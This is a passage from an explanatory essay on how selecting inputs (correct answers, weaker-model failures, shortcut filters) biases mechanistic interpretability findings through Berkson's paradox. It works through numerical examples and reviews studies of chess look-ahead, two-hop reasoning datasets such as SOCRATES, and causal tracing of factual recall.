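When either mechanism suffices and the model never guesses correctly, p₀₀ is 0 and the other three are 1, so the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0. It would still be 0 if the mechanisms often failed to produce the right answer, as long as no input could pass without at least one of them.

The formula also holds when A and B are already associated, so selection can hide a real link as well as create a false one. If two mechanisms have an odds ratio of 2 in the target distribution and the selection factor is 0.5, they look unrelated in the selected set.

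For independent mechanisms, Nguyen and colleagues also give the covariance that selection produces:

Cov(A, B | S=1) = P(A) × P(not A) × P(B) × P(not B) × (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / P(S=1)².

In the example with 720 right answers, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0 − 1) / 0.72², or about −0.097. Dividing by the standard deviations of A and B in the selected set gives the correlation of −0.53. Unlike the odds ratio, the covariance depends on how common the two mechanisms are, so the same filter can produce a strong correlation in one model and a weak one in another.

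**When independence survives.** The selection factor is 1, and the odds ratio is unchanged, when the probability of selection is the product of a term that depends only on A and a term that depends only on B:

P(S=1 | A, B) = f(A) × g(B).

If A and B are independent in the target distribution, it follows that

P(A, B | S=1) = P(A)f(A) × P(B)g(B) / P(S=1).

The right-hand side is again a product of a term in A and a term in B, so A and B remain independent in the selected set.

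This can happen when an input has to pass two separate filters, one affected only by A and the other only by B. Say the first filter passes 80% of inputs where A is active and 40% of the others, while the second passes 50% of inputs where B is active and all the others. Of the 1,000 inputs, the two filters together keep 72 with both mechanisms active, 96 with only A, 84 with only B and 112 with neither. A is active on 46% of the kept inputs whether or not B is active. The filters have not created a link, but they have raised the share of inputs on which A is active from 30% to 46%. Finding no correlation is therefore no evidence that a selected set is representative. (A weaker-model filter that depended only on B would also leave the two independent.)

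Selection can change the odds ratio between two mechanisms even when each adds to the chance of selection separately. Suppose a rule keeps 10% of inputs with neither mechanism active, 40% with either one alone and 70% with both. Each mechanism adds 30 percentage points, whether or not the other is active, but the selection factor is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.44. To leave the odds ratio unchanged, the rule would have to keep 160% of the inputs with both, which is impossible.

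Downey reports that Berkson found a negative correlation between the two diseases, but Nguyen and colleagues show that the 1946 paper contains examples of both signs. In one, diabetes alone makes a person about 1.39 times as likely to enter the hospital sample as someone with neither disease, and cholecystitis alone makes a person 1.10 times as likely. The product of these is 1.53, but having both diseases makes a person 2.30 times as likely to enter, so the odds ratio rises to 2.30 / 1.53, or 1.50. In the other example, which they adapted from a different table, the combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects, and the odds ratio falls to about 0.31. Both diseases make a person more likely to enter the sample in each example, so the sign must depend on more than that.

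Nguyen and colleagues prove a weaker rule. If each variable raises the chance of selection whatever the value of the other, the bias is negative among the kept cases, the dropped cases or both. If one raises the chance and the other lowers it, the bias is positive in at least one of these groups. For example, suppose a mechanism C tends to produce wrong answers, and the model is right 50% of the time with both A and C inactive, 90% with only A active, 10% with only C active and 70% with both active. Selecting the right answers then multiplies the odds ratio between A and C by about 3.9. It would look as though C activates A, when in fact the model is seldom right when C is active unless A is active too.

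Researchers may never see the group with the positive bias. Fenton (2020), in *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions*, simulated a population in which smoking had no effect on infection. Smokers were less likely to get tested, and infected people were more likely. Among those tested, 18% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers had COVID-19, so smoking seemed protective. It still seemed protective when Fenton changed the simulation so that smoking raised the risk of infection from 10% to 11%. The positive bias was among the untested people, whom a study of test results would leave out.

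**Activations that vary by degree.** Most activations are not simply on or off. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, extend the result to variables X and Y that can take many values. They write the selection rule as

log P(S=1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY,

where δ₃ measures the interaction between the two. If δ₃ is zero, the probability factors as before. If Y is on or off, selection multiplies the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in X by exp(δ₃). If Y is continuous and follows an ordinary linear regression on X with normally distributed errors, the slope changes by δ₃ times the variance of the errors. Reweighting the selected inputs does not adequately remove this bias if the model of selection leaves out the interaction.

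A sharp cutoff can reverse even a strong association. Downey found a correlation of 0.73 between the verbal and math scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college admission test. Among the 95 whose total was at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. Among those whose total was at least 1200 but below 1300, it was −0.84, because in such a narrow band a high score on one part nearly always means a low score on the other. Interpretability researchers create a similar band when they keep inputs that are hard for a weak model but that a stronger one can handle. Because the two cutoffs apply to different models, the effect may be weaker, but it could still be considerable.

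### What interventions protect against

Selecting inputs does not change the effect of an intervention on any particular input. The effect is the difference between a normal run and an altered run on that input, and neither run depends on whether the input passed a filter. If ablating A makes the model answer one of the 120 inputs wrongly, it would also do so if that input had come from a random sample.

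Researchers can therefore use an intervention to test whether A switches on when B fails. They ablate B and check whether A becomes active. In the hypothetical model, ablating B on the 420 inputs where only B is active makes the answer wrong, and A never switches on. If B's failure did activate A, A would switch on for at least some of these inputs, even though they all passed the success filter.

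Mean ablation is an exception, because it replaces an activation with its mean over the selected inputs. If A's activation is 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise, that mean is 0.30 over all 1,000 inputs but 0.42 over the 720 right ones, so the measured effect on the same input may differ. Replacing the activation with zero, or with its value on a comparison input fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

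An average of such effects is easier to bias, because it depends on which inputs are included. The table gives several measurements on all 1,000 inputs and on the 720 that the model gets right when either mechanism is enough for a correct answer.

| Measurement | All inputs | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| A is active | 30% | 42% |
| A is active, among inputs where B is inactive | 30% | 100% |
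| Correlation between A and B | 0 | −0.53 |
| Ablating A changes a right answer to a wrong one | 12% | 17% |
| Ablating B changes a right answer to a wrong one | 42% | 58% |
| Ablating B makes A active | 0% | 0% |

Only the last row is the same in both columns. The ablation results for A and B separately are correct for every input, but the success filter raises both percentages by removing inputs on which the ablation has no effect. (A is active on 30% of all inputs, but ablating it changes the answer on only 12%, because on the other 18% B is active too and gives the right answer without A.)

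Comparing intervention effects across inputs can reintroduce Berkson's paradox. A researcher might ablate A and B separately on each input, record whether the answer changes, and correlate the two results. The correlation is −0.31 over all inputs, because the answer depends on A only where B is inactive, and on B only where A is inactive. It is −0.53 over the inputs answered correctly. Each effect is real, but keeping only correct answers exaggerates how strongly they are related.

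Fenton makes a similar distinction in a second COVID-19 simulation, in which healthcare workers are more stressed, more exposed to the virus and more likely to get tested. To find the effect of stress on severe illness in the general population, Fenton had to both set stress directly, so that it no longer depended on a person's job, and stop restricting the data to people who had taken a test. Ablation and patching correspond to the first step. They set an activation directly, so that it no longer depends on whatever normally produces it, but they don't bring back the inputs that the researcher left out.

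### Probes, attention patterns and correlations

Methods that only observe activations don't have even this partial protection. For example, researchers often use probes to decide where in a network some information is. Suppose a layer of the hypothetical model records whether B is active and contains nothing about A. A probe trained on the 720 right answers to detect A can learn to predict that A is active only when B is inactive. It will be correct on all 120 inputs where B is inactive and on 420 of the 600 where B is active, which is 75% of the total. Always answering "inactive" would score only 58%, so the researcher would probably conclude that the layer contains information about A.

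Over all 1,000 inputs, the same probe scores 54%, which is worse than the 70% from always answering "inactive". On the 280 inputs that the model gets wrong, the probe always incorrectly predicts that A is active. Testing the probe on new inputs that had passed the same success filter would not reveal this, because its accuracy would again be about 75%.

Attention patterns can mislead researchers in the same way. If A and B were attention heads, attention plots for the inputs the model answered correctly would show A attending to its usual place whenever B did not, and a researcher might describe this as a division of labour. Grouping components whose activity rises and falls together has the same weakness, since some of the groups may result from the filter. The correlations accurately describe the selected inputs, but they don't show that one component influences another, or that the two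 would be related on other inputs.

The look-ahead study of Leela reports both an observation and an intervention on the attention head L12H12. The weight linking the target squares of the third and first moves was often the head's largest, but this observation alone does not show whether the weight had any influence on the move. The researchers also set this weight to zero, and the log odds of the correct move sometimes fell sharply. Both frequencies could be quite different in ordinary games. But in each puzzle where the log odds fell, the weight did contribute to the network's choice, and no filter on the puzzles could have produced that result.

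Genetics has a comparable research design, in which scientists select patients whose outcomes the usual predictor gets wrong, such as people who developed a disease despite a low genetic risk score. *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation* describes such groups as valuable for discovery, but warns that selection can distort the relations between variables within them. Interpretability researchers could similarly use correlations in a selected set to propose links between mechanisms, then test those links with interventions. A researcher who suspects that A takes over from B can immediately ablate B on the selected inputs. To learn how often the two are active together when the model is in use, the researcher must also measure them on the inputs the filter removed.

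## Keeping inputs that a weaker model or a shortcut fails on

A model can often reach the right answer in more than one way, and a shortcut can hide the process a researcher wants to study. If a language model is asked for the national anthem of the country where a certain actor was born, it might recall the country and then its anthem, or it might name the best-known anthem and happen to be right. To separate these cases, researchers run a simpler method on every input and keep only the inputs on which it fails. The simpler method can be a weaker model, as in the chess study, or the studied model itself with part of the input missing.

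The reasoning is that if a simple method fails on an input and the studied model succeeds, the success must come from something the simple method lacks. This inference holds only if the simple method has every shortcut the studied model has and never fails by accident.

### The effect on mechanisms A and B

The example of mechanisms A and B shows how this filter helps and what it distorts. The sophisticated computation A is active on 300 of the 1,000 inputs and the shortcut B on 600, and either is enough for a right answer. Suppose a weaker model has learned a version of B but nothing like A. It solves 90% of the inputs where B is active and guesses 5% of the others correctly. If a researcher keeps only the inputs that the studied model gets right and the weaker model gets wrong, an input the studied model gets right is kept with probability 0.1 where B is active and 0.95 where it is not.

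That leaves 18 inputs with both mechanisms active, 42 with only B and 114 with only A. The total is 174, or 17.4% of all inputs. A is active on 132 of them, so its share has risen from 30% to 76%.

| Measurement | All inputs | Right answers | Right answers that one weaker model misses | Right answers that two weaker models miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 720 | 174 | 114 |
| A is active | 30% | 42% | 76% | 96% |
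| B is active | 60% | 83% | 34% | 5% |
| Ablating A makes a right answer wrong | 12% | 17% | 66% | 95% |
| Ablating B makes a right answer wrong | 42% | 58% | 24% | 4% |

(The last column assumes that the second weaker model is as good as the first, and that its accidental failures fall on different inputs.)

The higher share of A makes the mechanism easier to find and study in parts, and the filtered inputs are enough to support a claim that it exists. To see A at work 100 times, a researcher would need about 333 random inputs but only 132 filtered ones. B is also inactive on most of the filtered inputs, so it can't compensate when the researcher ablates A.

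It would be a mistake to read 76% as A's prevalence, or to rank the mechanisms by their effects on the filtered inputs. Ablating B spoils 3.5 times as many answers as ablating A over all inputs, but on the 174 filtered inputs, ablating A spoils 2.7 times as many as ablating B. A stricter filter makes A easier to study but makes the estimate of its prevalence less accurate, as the last column shows.

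The reasoning behind the filter also fails for 42 of the 174 inputs that pass, about a quarter, because A is inactive on them and the right answer comes from B. The weaker model misses only a tenth of the inputs where B is active, but there are 600 of those, compared with only 120 where A alone gives the answer. Screening for a rare disease produces many false positives for the same reason, even when the test is good.

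A's higher share depends on combining the two filters. If the researcher kept every input the weaker model got wrong, regardless of whether the studied model got it right, 440 inputs would remain and A would be active on 132 of them, which is 30% again. The weaker model's failure shows only that B probably didn't work, so the researcher also needs the studied model's success to suggest that A did.

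### Blind spots of the weaker model

The studied model may have shortcuts that the weaker model never learned. Suppose it has a second shortcut, C, which is active on 10% of inputs independently of A and B and also gives the right answer. C alone would then produce 19% of the right answers where B is inactive. The weaker model fails on nearly all of the inputs behind that 19%, so they pass the filter. A researcher who credits A with every right answer where B is inactive would be wrong about roughly one in five of them.

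The danger is greater when the two models have different architectures. For example, a weaker model that can read only the last few hundred words of a document will fail whenever the obvious cue comes earlier than that. If the model being studied reads the whole document, it can use that cue without sophisticated reasoning.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much a filtered dataset depends on the model used to filter it. They filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 pretrained models in turn. Their algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representations, removes the inputs that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats. In most cases, the first round removed more than half the dataset. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining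 inputs.

Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models. In MNLI, one of the datasets, models have to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and a similar dataset, the strongest filters left the scores so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

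Performance dropped most for the model used as the filter. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the filters, so some of the difficulty must be specific to the pretrained model, not just to a single fine-tuning run.

They saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool a particular model. In its second and third rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, but the target model, RoBERTa-Large, did markedly worse.

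These experiments measured accuracy, not mechanisms, but they show that an input can be hard for one model without being hard in general. The reasoning behind the filter assumes that the inputs it keeps are hard in general. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of models into one filter, which takes more compute but may reduce the extra harm to any one model's accuracy. For interpretability, a diverse filter would remove more kinds of shortcut, but it would still keep any input that the studied model solves with a shortcut only it uses.

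A weaker model from the same family as the studied model shares more of its shortcuts than a model from another family would, so filtering with it removes more of the inputs that those shortcuts solve. But the remaining inputs are likely to be unusually hard for the studied model too, and more of its right answers on them may be due to chance.

### Failures that happen by chance

A model might have a 90% chance of solving each of 800 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of another 200. If it tries each question once, it will fail on about 80 of the first group and 180 of the second. About 31% of these 260 "hard" questions are ones it usually solves, and on a second try it would solve about 35% of the 260. This is regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again.

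A model with fixed weights and no random sampling fails on the same inputs every time, but which inputs those are may depend on chance events in training. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Two such copies differed by 0.1% in overall accuracy on MNLI but gave different answers to about 8% of the questions. Between two sizes of BERT, the larger was right and the smaller wrong on 7% of the questions.

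If two equally accurate copies of a model disagree on 8% of questions, each can be right on up to 4% of the questions while the other is wrong. So even if the "stronger" model were a second copy of the weaker one, more than half as many questions might pass the filter as with the real stronger model. To reduce this noise, Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies of each size and used the share of copies that answered each question correctly. Few interpretability researchers have the compute for that, but they can often retrain a handful of small models.

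**Noisy selection in ImageNet-v2.** The best-measured case of this bias comes from image recognition. ImageNet-v2 was an attempt to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, using the same method. Models scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to how the ImageNet-v2 builders had chosen the photos, rather than to a failure to generalise.

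The builders wanted the new photos to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. For each photo, they asked about ten people whether it matched its label, then picked new photos so that the rates of agreement matched those in ImageNet. But the new photos came from a raw pool in which true agreement was generally lower. When a photo from that pool scored as high as an ImageNet photo, its score was often higher than its true agreement rate by chance.

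Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time, the kept coins look the same as the rigged ones, but another ten flips would tell them apart. In the original data, average agreement was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the copy. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people about each photo, agreement was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the copy. They attribute the general rise to better screening of the annotators and other changes in the setup. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained.

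They also give a simple formula for the problem. If the builders estimate agreement from n people per photo, the selected set is a mixture of two distributions:

selected set = n/(n + α + β) × intended distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × raw pool,

where α and β describe how true agreement varies in the raw pool. In their illustration both are 2. With ten people per photo, 29% of the mixture is then still the raw pool, and with 40 people it is 9%.

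The same kind of statistical model applies to repeated failures. Suppose a weaker model's true success rates vary across inputs as in this illustration, with an average of 50%. The inputs it fails once still have an average success rate of 40%, and those it fails ten times in a row have an average of 14%. A researcher can measure how far a filter falls short by rerunning the weaker model on the selected inputs, with new random samples or a retrained copy, and reporting how many it now solves.

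**Selecting by disagreement between models.** In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) compared a larger and a smaller model from each of two families, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. They ran each model ten times on each question and kept the question if the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Repeating the runs is a good defence against selecting questions by chance. If both models had a true success rate of 50% on a question, the larger one would succeed and the smaller one fail in a quarter of single-run comparisons, but the chance of a 60-point gap over ten runs would be only about 0.6%.

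Lin and Huang's inferences from the selected questions are less secure. Another language model read pairs of solutions to each question, was told that the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong, and listed two to five reasons for the larger model's success. After grouping these reasons, Lin and Huang conclude that larger models are better at using a problem's constraints to rule out false paths. They may be right, but the larger models scored only six or seven points higher on average, and the selected questions are the ones where their lead was greatest. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure on questions that the smaller model wins. If it produced much the same reasons, they would describe any successful solution rather than the effect of size. Zhong and colleagues found such questions for BERT, where their smallest model beat their largest on at least 4% of MNLI.

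Researchers can also use disagreement between models to pick out single tokens within an answer. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) scores every token by how much a base model's predictions differ from those of a stronger reasoning model. One of its scores is the expected negative log probability that the reasoning model assigns to the base model's choices. This score is high when the two models disagree, but also when they agree that many continuations are equally likely. If both spread their predictions evenly over the same eight tokens, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1, and if both are certain of the same token, it is zero. The researchers also measure the base model's uncertainty, and subtracting it from the score leaves only the disagreement.

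Even a consistent difference between two models may not require a new mechanism. Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared versions of the language model T5 with 60 million to 3 billion parameters in *Predicting on the Edge*. The larger models improved most on examples where the smallest was nearly undecided. Where it was confident, they often did no better, even if it made a fair number of mistakes. When sorting questions by topic, the larger models did better only on examples where the smallest model's accuracy was below about 75%. Disagreement among retrained copies of the small model about an example predicted the larger model's improvement even better than the small model's uncertainty did.

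So a filter that keeps inputs the weak model misses and the strong model solves will mostly keep inputs the weak model only narrowly misses, and a slightly more accurate version of the same shortcut may be enough to solve those. Narayan and colleagues studied older fine-tuned models, and the pattern may be different in chess networks or current language models. Researchers can account for this problem by looking at the weaker model's confidence. Inputs that it gets confidently wrong are better candidates for finding a different mechanism in the strong model than inputs that it narrowly misses. The chess filter partly did this by requiring the small network to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.

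### Wrong and ambiguous answers

A weaker model can also "fail" because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are mislabeled. The weaker model solves 90% of the other 980 and matches the wrong key on one of the 20. It then fails on 98 correctly labeled questions and 19 mislabeled ones, so the mislabeled share rises from 2% to 16%. Requiring the studied model to match the key removes most of the mislabeled questions, since it too will seldom match a wrong key. If it solves half of the 98 correctly labeled questions and matches the key on one of the 19 mislabeled ones, the share returns to 2%. But on a mislabeled question that passes both filters, the studied model has given the same wrong answer as the key, and a researcher who looks for a sophisticated computation there will be misled.

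Phang and colleagues found this concentration in the two datasets where five people had labelled each example. The stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed about the examples that remained. They had agreed far more often about the examples removed in the first round. Low agreement can mean that an example is difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and the researchers could not tell which. When Zhong and colleagues checked examples that a small BERT reliably got right and a large one reliably got wrong, they judged 9% to 10% of the labels to be wrong, compared with 0% to 5% in the rest of the data. Most of the labels were correct, so labelling errors explain only part of the pattern.

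*Doc2CI* (2026), a study of how language models write configuration files for automated software builds, shows the same problem in recent models. The researchers examined 852 descriptions for which the best output was close to the reference file and the worst was far from it. Most of these gaps did not reflect a difference in ability. In one case, the instruction to use Ubuntu 22.04 led two models to write different settings, both correct. In another, the reference file was for a different tool. Chess largely avoids this problem because an engine can check whether a move wins. In language tasks, someone needs to read a sample of the selected inputs before treating them as hard.

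### Comparison inputs from the same weaker model

In a patching experiment, researchers can use the weaker model again to choose the comparison inputs. Jenner and colleagues did this to find changes to the board that affected Leela much more than the weaker model.

In the example with A and B, the researcher would similarly look for a change that makes the studied model's answer wrong but leaves B unchanged. No such change exists for the 60 filtered inputs where B is active, because B alone is enough for a right answer. The researcher would have to drop those inputs, and A would be active on all of the remaining 114. Patching B on the remaining inputs would do nothing, since B has the same value in both runs. The model would therefore appear to rely entirely on A, although ablating B over all inputs would spoil more than three times as many answers as ablating A.

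Real shortcuts are less clear-cut, but the bias is in the same direction, because choosing comparison inputs this way keeps the two runs similar in whatever the two models share. Ablating each component on the same inputs, or patching from comparison inputs chosen without the weaker model, could reveal the shared components. The results would probably be noisier, as they were when the chess researchers patched from unrelated puzzles.

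### Removing shortcuts from two-hop questions

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can test each input for it without using a weaker model, as studies of two-hop questions do. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that the performer is John Lennon, the question's bridge entity, and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. If it answers without writing Lennon's name, it may have taken both steps internally. Or it may have linked "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, or just named a famous spouse.

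Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave each of six language models two shortened versions of every question, which in this example were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the question for that model, which removed 10% to 14% of the questions. They then kept questions for which the model got both the full question and its first step right, and sampled up to 100 for each type of bridge entity. This left between 172 and 656 questions per model.

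To see when the model identifies Lennon, Biran and colleagues copied the activation at the end of "Imagine" into another prompt, one that makes the model describe whatever the activation represents. The description named the bridge entity (here, Lennon) for 46% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model. The bridge entity typically appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared in later ones, at the last word of the question. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17. They conclude that the models take the two steps in order, but add that other pathways most likely exist.

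Their filter can discard questions on which the model does reason in two steps, because a model that can guess an answer may still work it out when given the full question. In the example with A and B, a perfect test for the shortcut would remove all 600 inputs where B is active, including 180 of the 300 where A is active. Given the second shortened prompt, "The spouse of Imagine is", a model may also recall Lennon and then his wife, which the test would count as a shortcut even though it uses the bridge entity. The test would also miss a shortcut that depends on the whole phrase, because the shortened prompts wouldn't trigger it.

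**SOCRATES.** Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, argue that the earlier work overlooked shortcuts from the subject of a question to its answer. This is too harsh, since the second shortened prompt is meant to catch them. But that prompt reveals an association only if the model happens to produce the answer. Yang and colleagues looked for such associations in their likely source, the training text.

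The SOCRATES dataset began as about 100,000 questions from Wikidata. The researchers removed every question whose subject and answer, under any of their names, appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training sets. That left about 32,000 questions, which they reduced to 7,232 by thinning out the most common type.

Other filters removed questions that a model could answer by a different coincidence. They would remove one of the paper's own examples, the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because the answer, the United States, is also where she was born. For questions about the country of a person or university, the researchers also had two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either was right. This keeps people like Natalie Portman,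 who was born in Israel, and removes the many whose names suggest the right country.

The main measure is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers without writing out the bridge entity, counting only questions for which it knows both separate facts. The researchers tested 41 models. Two of the strongest at the time did poorly overall, but their scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity.

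| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are so low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%) have a year as the intermediate answer, and only 166 have a country. A typical year question asks who won a certain Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. If the scored questions had been split evenly between the two types, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The filter caused much of this imbalance, because a person and a fact about that person's country often appear in the same document, while a person and a prizewinner from the year of their birth seldom do. Yang and colleagues point this out and recommend analysing each type separately.

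The same check on an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, shows how much a shortcut filter can change the mix of questions. For 85% of its 8,693 questions, the subject and answer appear together somewhere in a large training set. Removing those questions would eliminate every question about the capital of a celebrity's country and raise the share of questions about the country's name in Urdu from 5% to 29%.

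SOCRATES may wrongly discard some inputs when it filters out pairs of names that appear in the same document, because a model may not have learned any link between them. The filter also removes many of the subjects that models know best, because famous people appear in more documents. If models combine facts more reliably about subjects they know well, the low scores on SOCRATES partly reflect how obscure the remaining subjects are.

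The rule for guesses introduces a smaller bias. Yang and colleagues drop a question if the model answers it correctly both in full and with the subject missing. If the model could have guessed the answer but gets the full question wrong, the question stays in as a failure. Say a model knows both facts for 100 questions and could guess 20 of them. It gets 15 of those 20 right and 40 of the other 80. The rule drops the 15, so the model scores 40 out of 85, or 47%. Dropping all 20 would give 40 out of 80, or 50%. Biran and colleagues avoid this bias by dropping a question whenever a shortened version gives the answer.

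The high scores on country questions seem sound. Yang and colleagues also removed every country question whose subject and answer appear together on any page Google Search could find. This lowered the scores by an average of only 3% of their value in the five models with enough questions left to compare.

They had better evidence for OLMo 7B, whose developers have published all of its training text in order, so they could confirm that a subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model at some point knew both facts and never seemed to be guessing. It combined the facts correctly for 13 of these, and for 12 of the 13 it began to do so only after learning both. This is a small number, but it strongly supports an existence claim, because a direct association between subject and answer is very unlikely.

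To estimate how much shortcuts inflate scores, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the filters, and scored it without removing guesses. Average scores were about three times as high as on the filtered dataset. The imbalance between countries and years can't explain the difference, because the question types were matched. But the unfiltered dataset presumably has more well-known subjects, so some of the difference may come from two-step reasoning that works better for familiar names. Comparing equally well-known subjects across the two datasets would show how much of the difference this explains.

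## Keeping only the inputs the model gets right

The studies of look-ahead and of two-hop questions used different filters against shortcuts, but both also dropped every input that the model got wrong. There are good reasons for this success filter, though it has two drawbacks. Right answers can come from several mechanisms at once, and the filter hides whatever makes the model fail.

### Why researchers drop wrong answers

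Many patching experiments damage a right answer and then try to restore it, so they need a right answer to start from. For this reason, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, kept only the test examples that their model got right. The model was a small transformer that does arithmetic in hidden steps instead of writing out its working. A typical problem multiplies two numbers, adds 1, keeps the remainder after division by 50, and repeats this with a third number. The researchers changed one of the numbers, copied in activations from the original run, and measured how often the right answer came back. When they had changed the second number, copying a single activation from the start of the hidden steps restored the answer every time.

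A correct answer also narrows down what to look for, as in the chess study, whereas an average over errors with different causes would be hard to interpret.

The filter does little harm when the model is nearly always right, but it removes more inputs as the task gets harder. Liang and Pan found that when the model had to compute a remainder and the divisor was a prime number, accuracy dropped and traces of intermediate steps weakened or disappeared. The few right answers that pass the filter in such cases may not be typical of what the model does.

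Some researchers require the model to clearly prefer the right answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares the model's scores for a true and a false answer, and keeps a fact only if the margins are large enough. One of its prompts is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as the false one. A model could pass this test without knowing anything about the road, because the road's name contains the answer.

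### What 1,209 "known" facts contain

The best-known claim about where language models store facts comes from experiments on prompts the model answered correctly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the words of the subject, here "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. Then they restored one internal state to its value from a normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

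The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over about 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 of 48 at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They accounted for up to 6.6 points at that word, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

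In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then asked how the model retrieves these facts. They stopped the last word of the prompt from attending to the subject in a window of layers, which lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They also analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, 1,209 of them for GPT-2 XL.

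The prompts came from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked whether these 1,209 "known" items test knowledge. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling her birthplace, or it may only be relying on her name sounding Swedish.

To detect the second possibility, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL reduced prompts. One says that a name is common in the following country and lets the model name the country. Another replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It". They flagged an item if the original answer was among the ten most likely continuations. They flagged 510 items (42%), 335 because of the wording of the prompt, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. They also used page views of the subject's Wikipedia article to estimate whether the model could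 have memorised the fact. About 365 items had fewer than 1,000 views, which makes memorisation unlikely.

| Subject | Possible heuristic | No heuristic found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Better known | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

(The popularity scores cover 1,181 of the 1,209 items.)

Only 478 items, or 40%, passed both checks, but these aren't exactly the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls. Some of the flagged answers may be recalled, since a model can have memorised that a person is Italian even if it could also guess this from the name. The checks can also miss heuristics, and they can't detect lucky guesses because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact. If page views are a good guide to what the model has memorised, many of the answers to the 193 unflagged obscure items must have come from somewhere other than memory.

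Adding noise to the subject gives more direct evidence. For 22 items, the noise made the right answer more likely. For another 37, it reduced the answer's probability by less than 40%, including one where the model only has to complete "ice" with "hockey". Eight items contain the word "not", as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" counts as correct. These items are too few to change the averages much, but they show that a model can get an item right without knowing the fact it is meant to test.

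### Separating recall from heuristics and guesses

Saynova and colleagues built datasets called PRISM that separate four scenarios. The prompts cover seven kinds of fact, such as place of birth and citizenship, with at least five wordings for each. An answer counts as stable if it is among the model's three most likely continuations for at least five wordings. The datasets differ from model to model because they depend on each model's answers. The table shows the datasets for GPT-2 XL.

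| Scenario | What the researchers kept | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | stable, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no heuristic found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristics | stable answers about invented names, with one kind of heuristic found | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | 8,352 |
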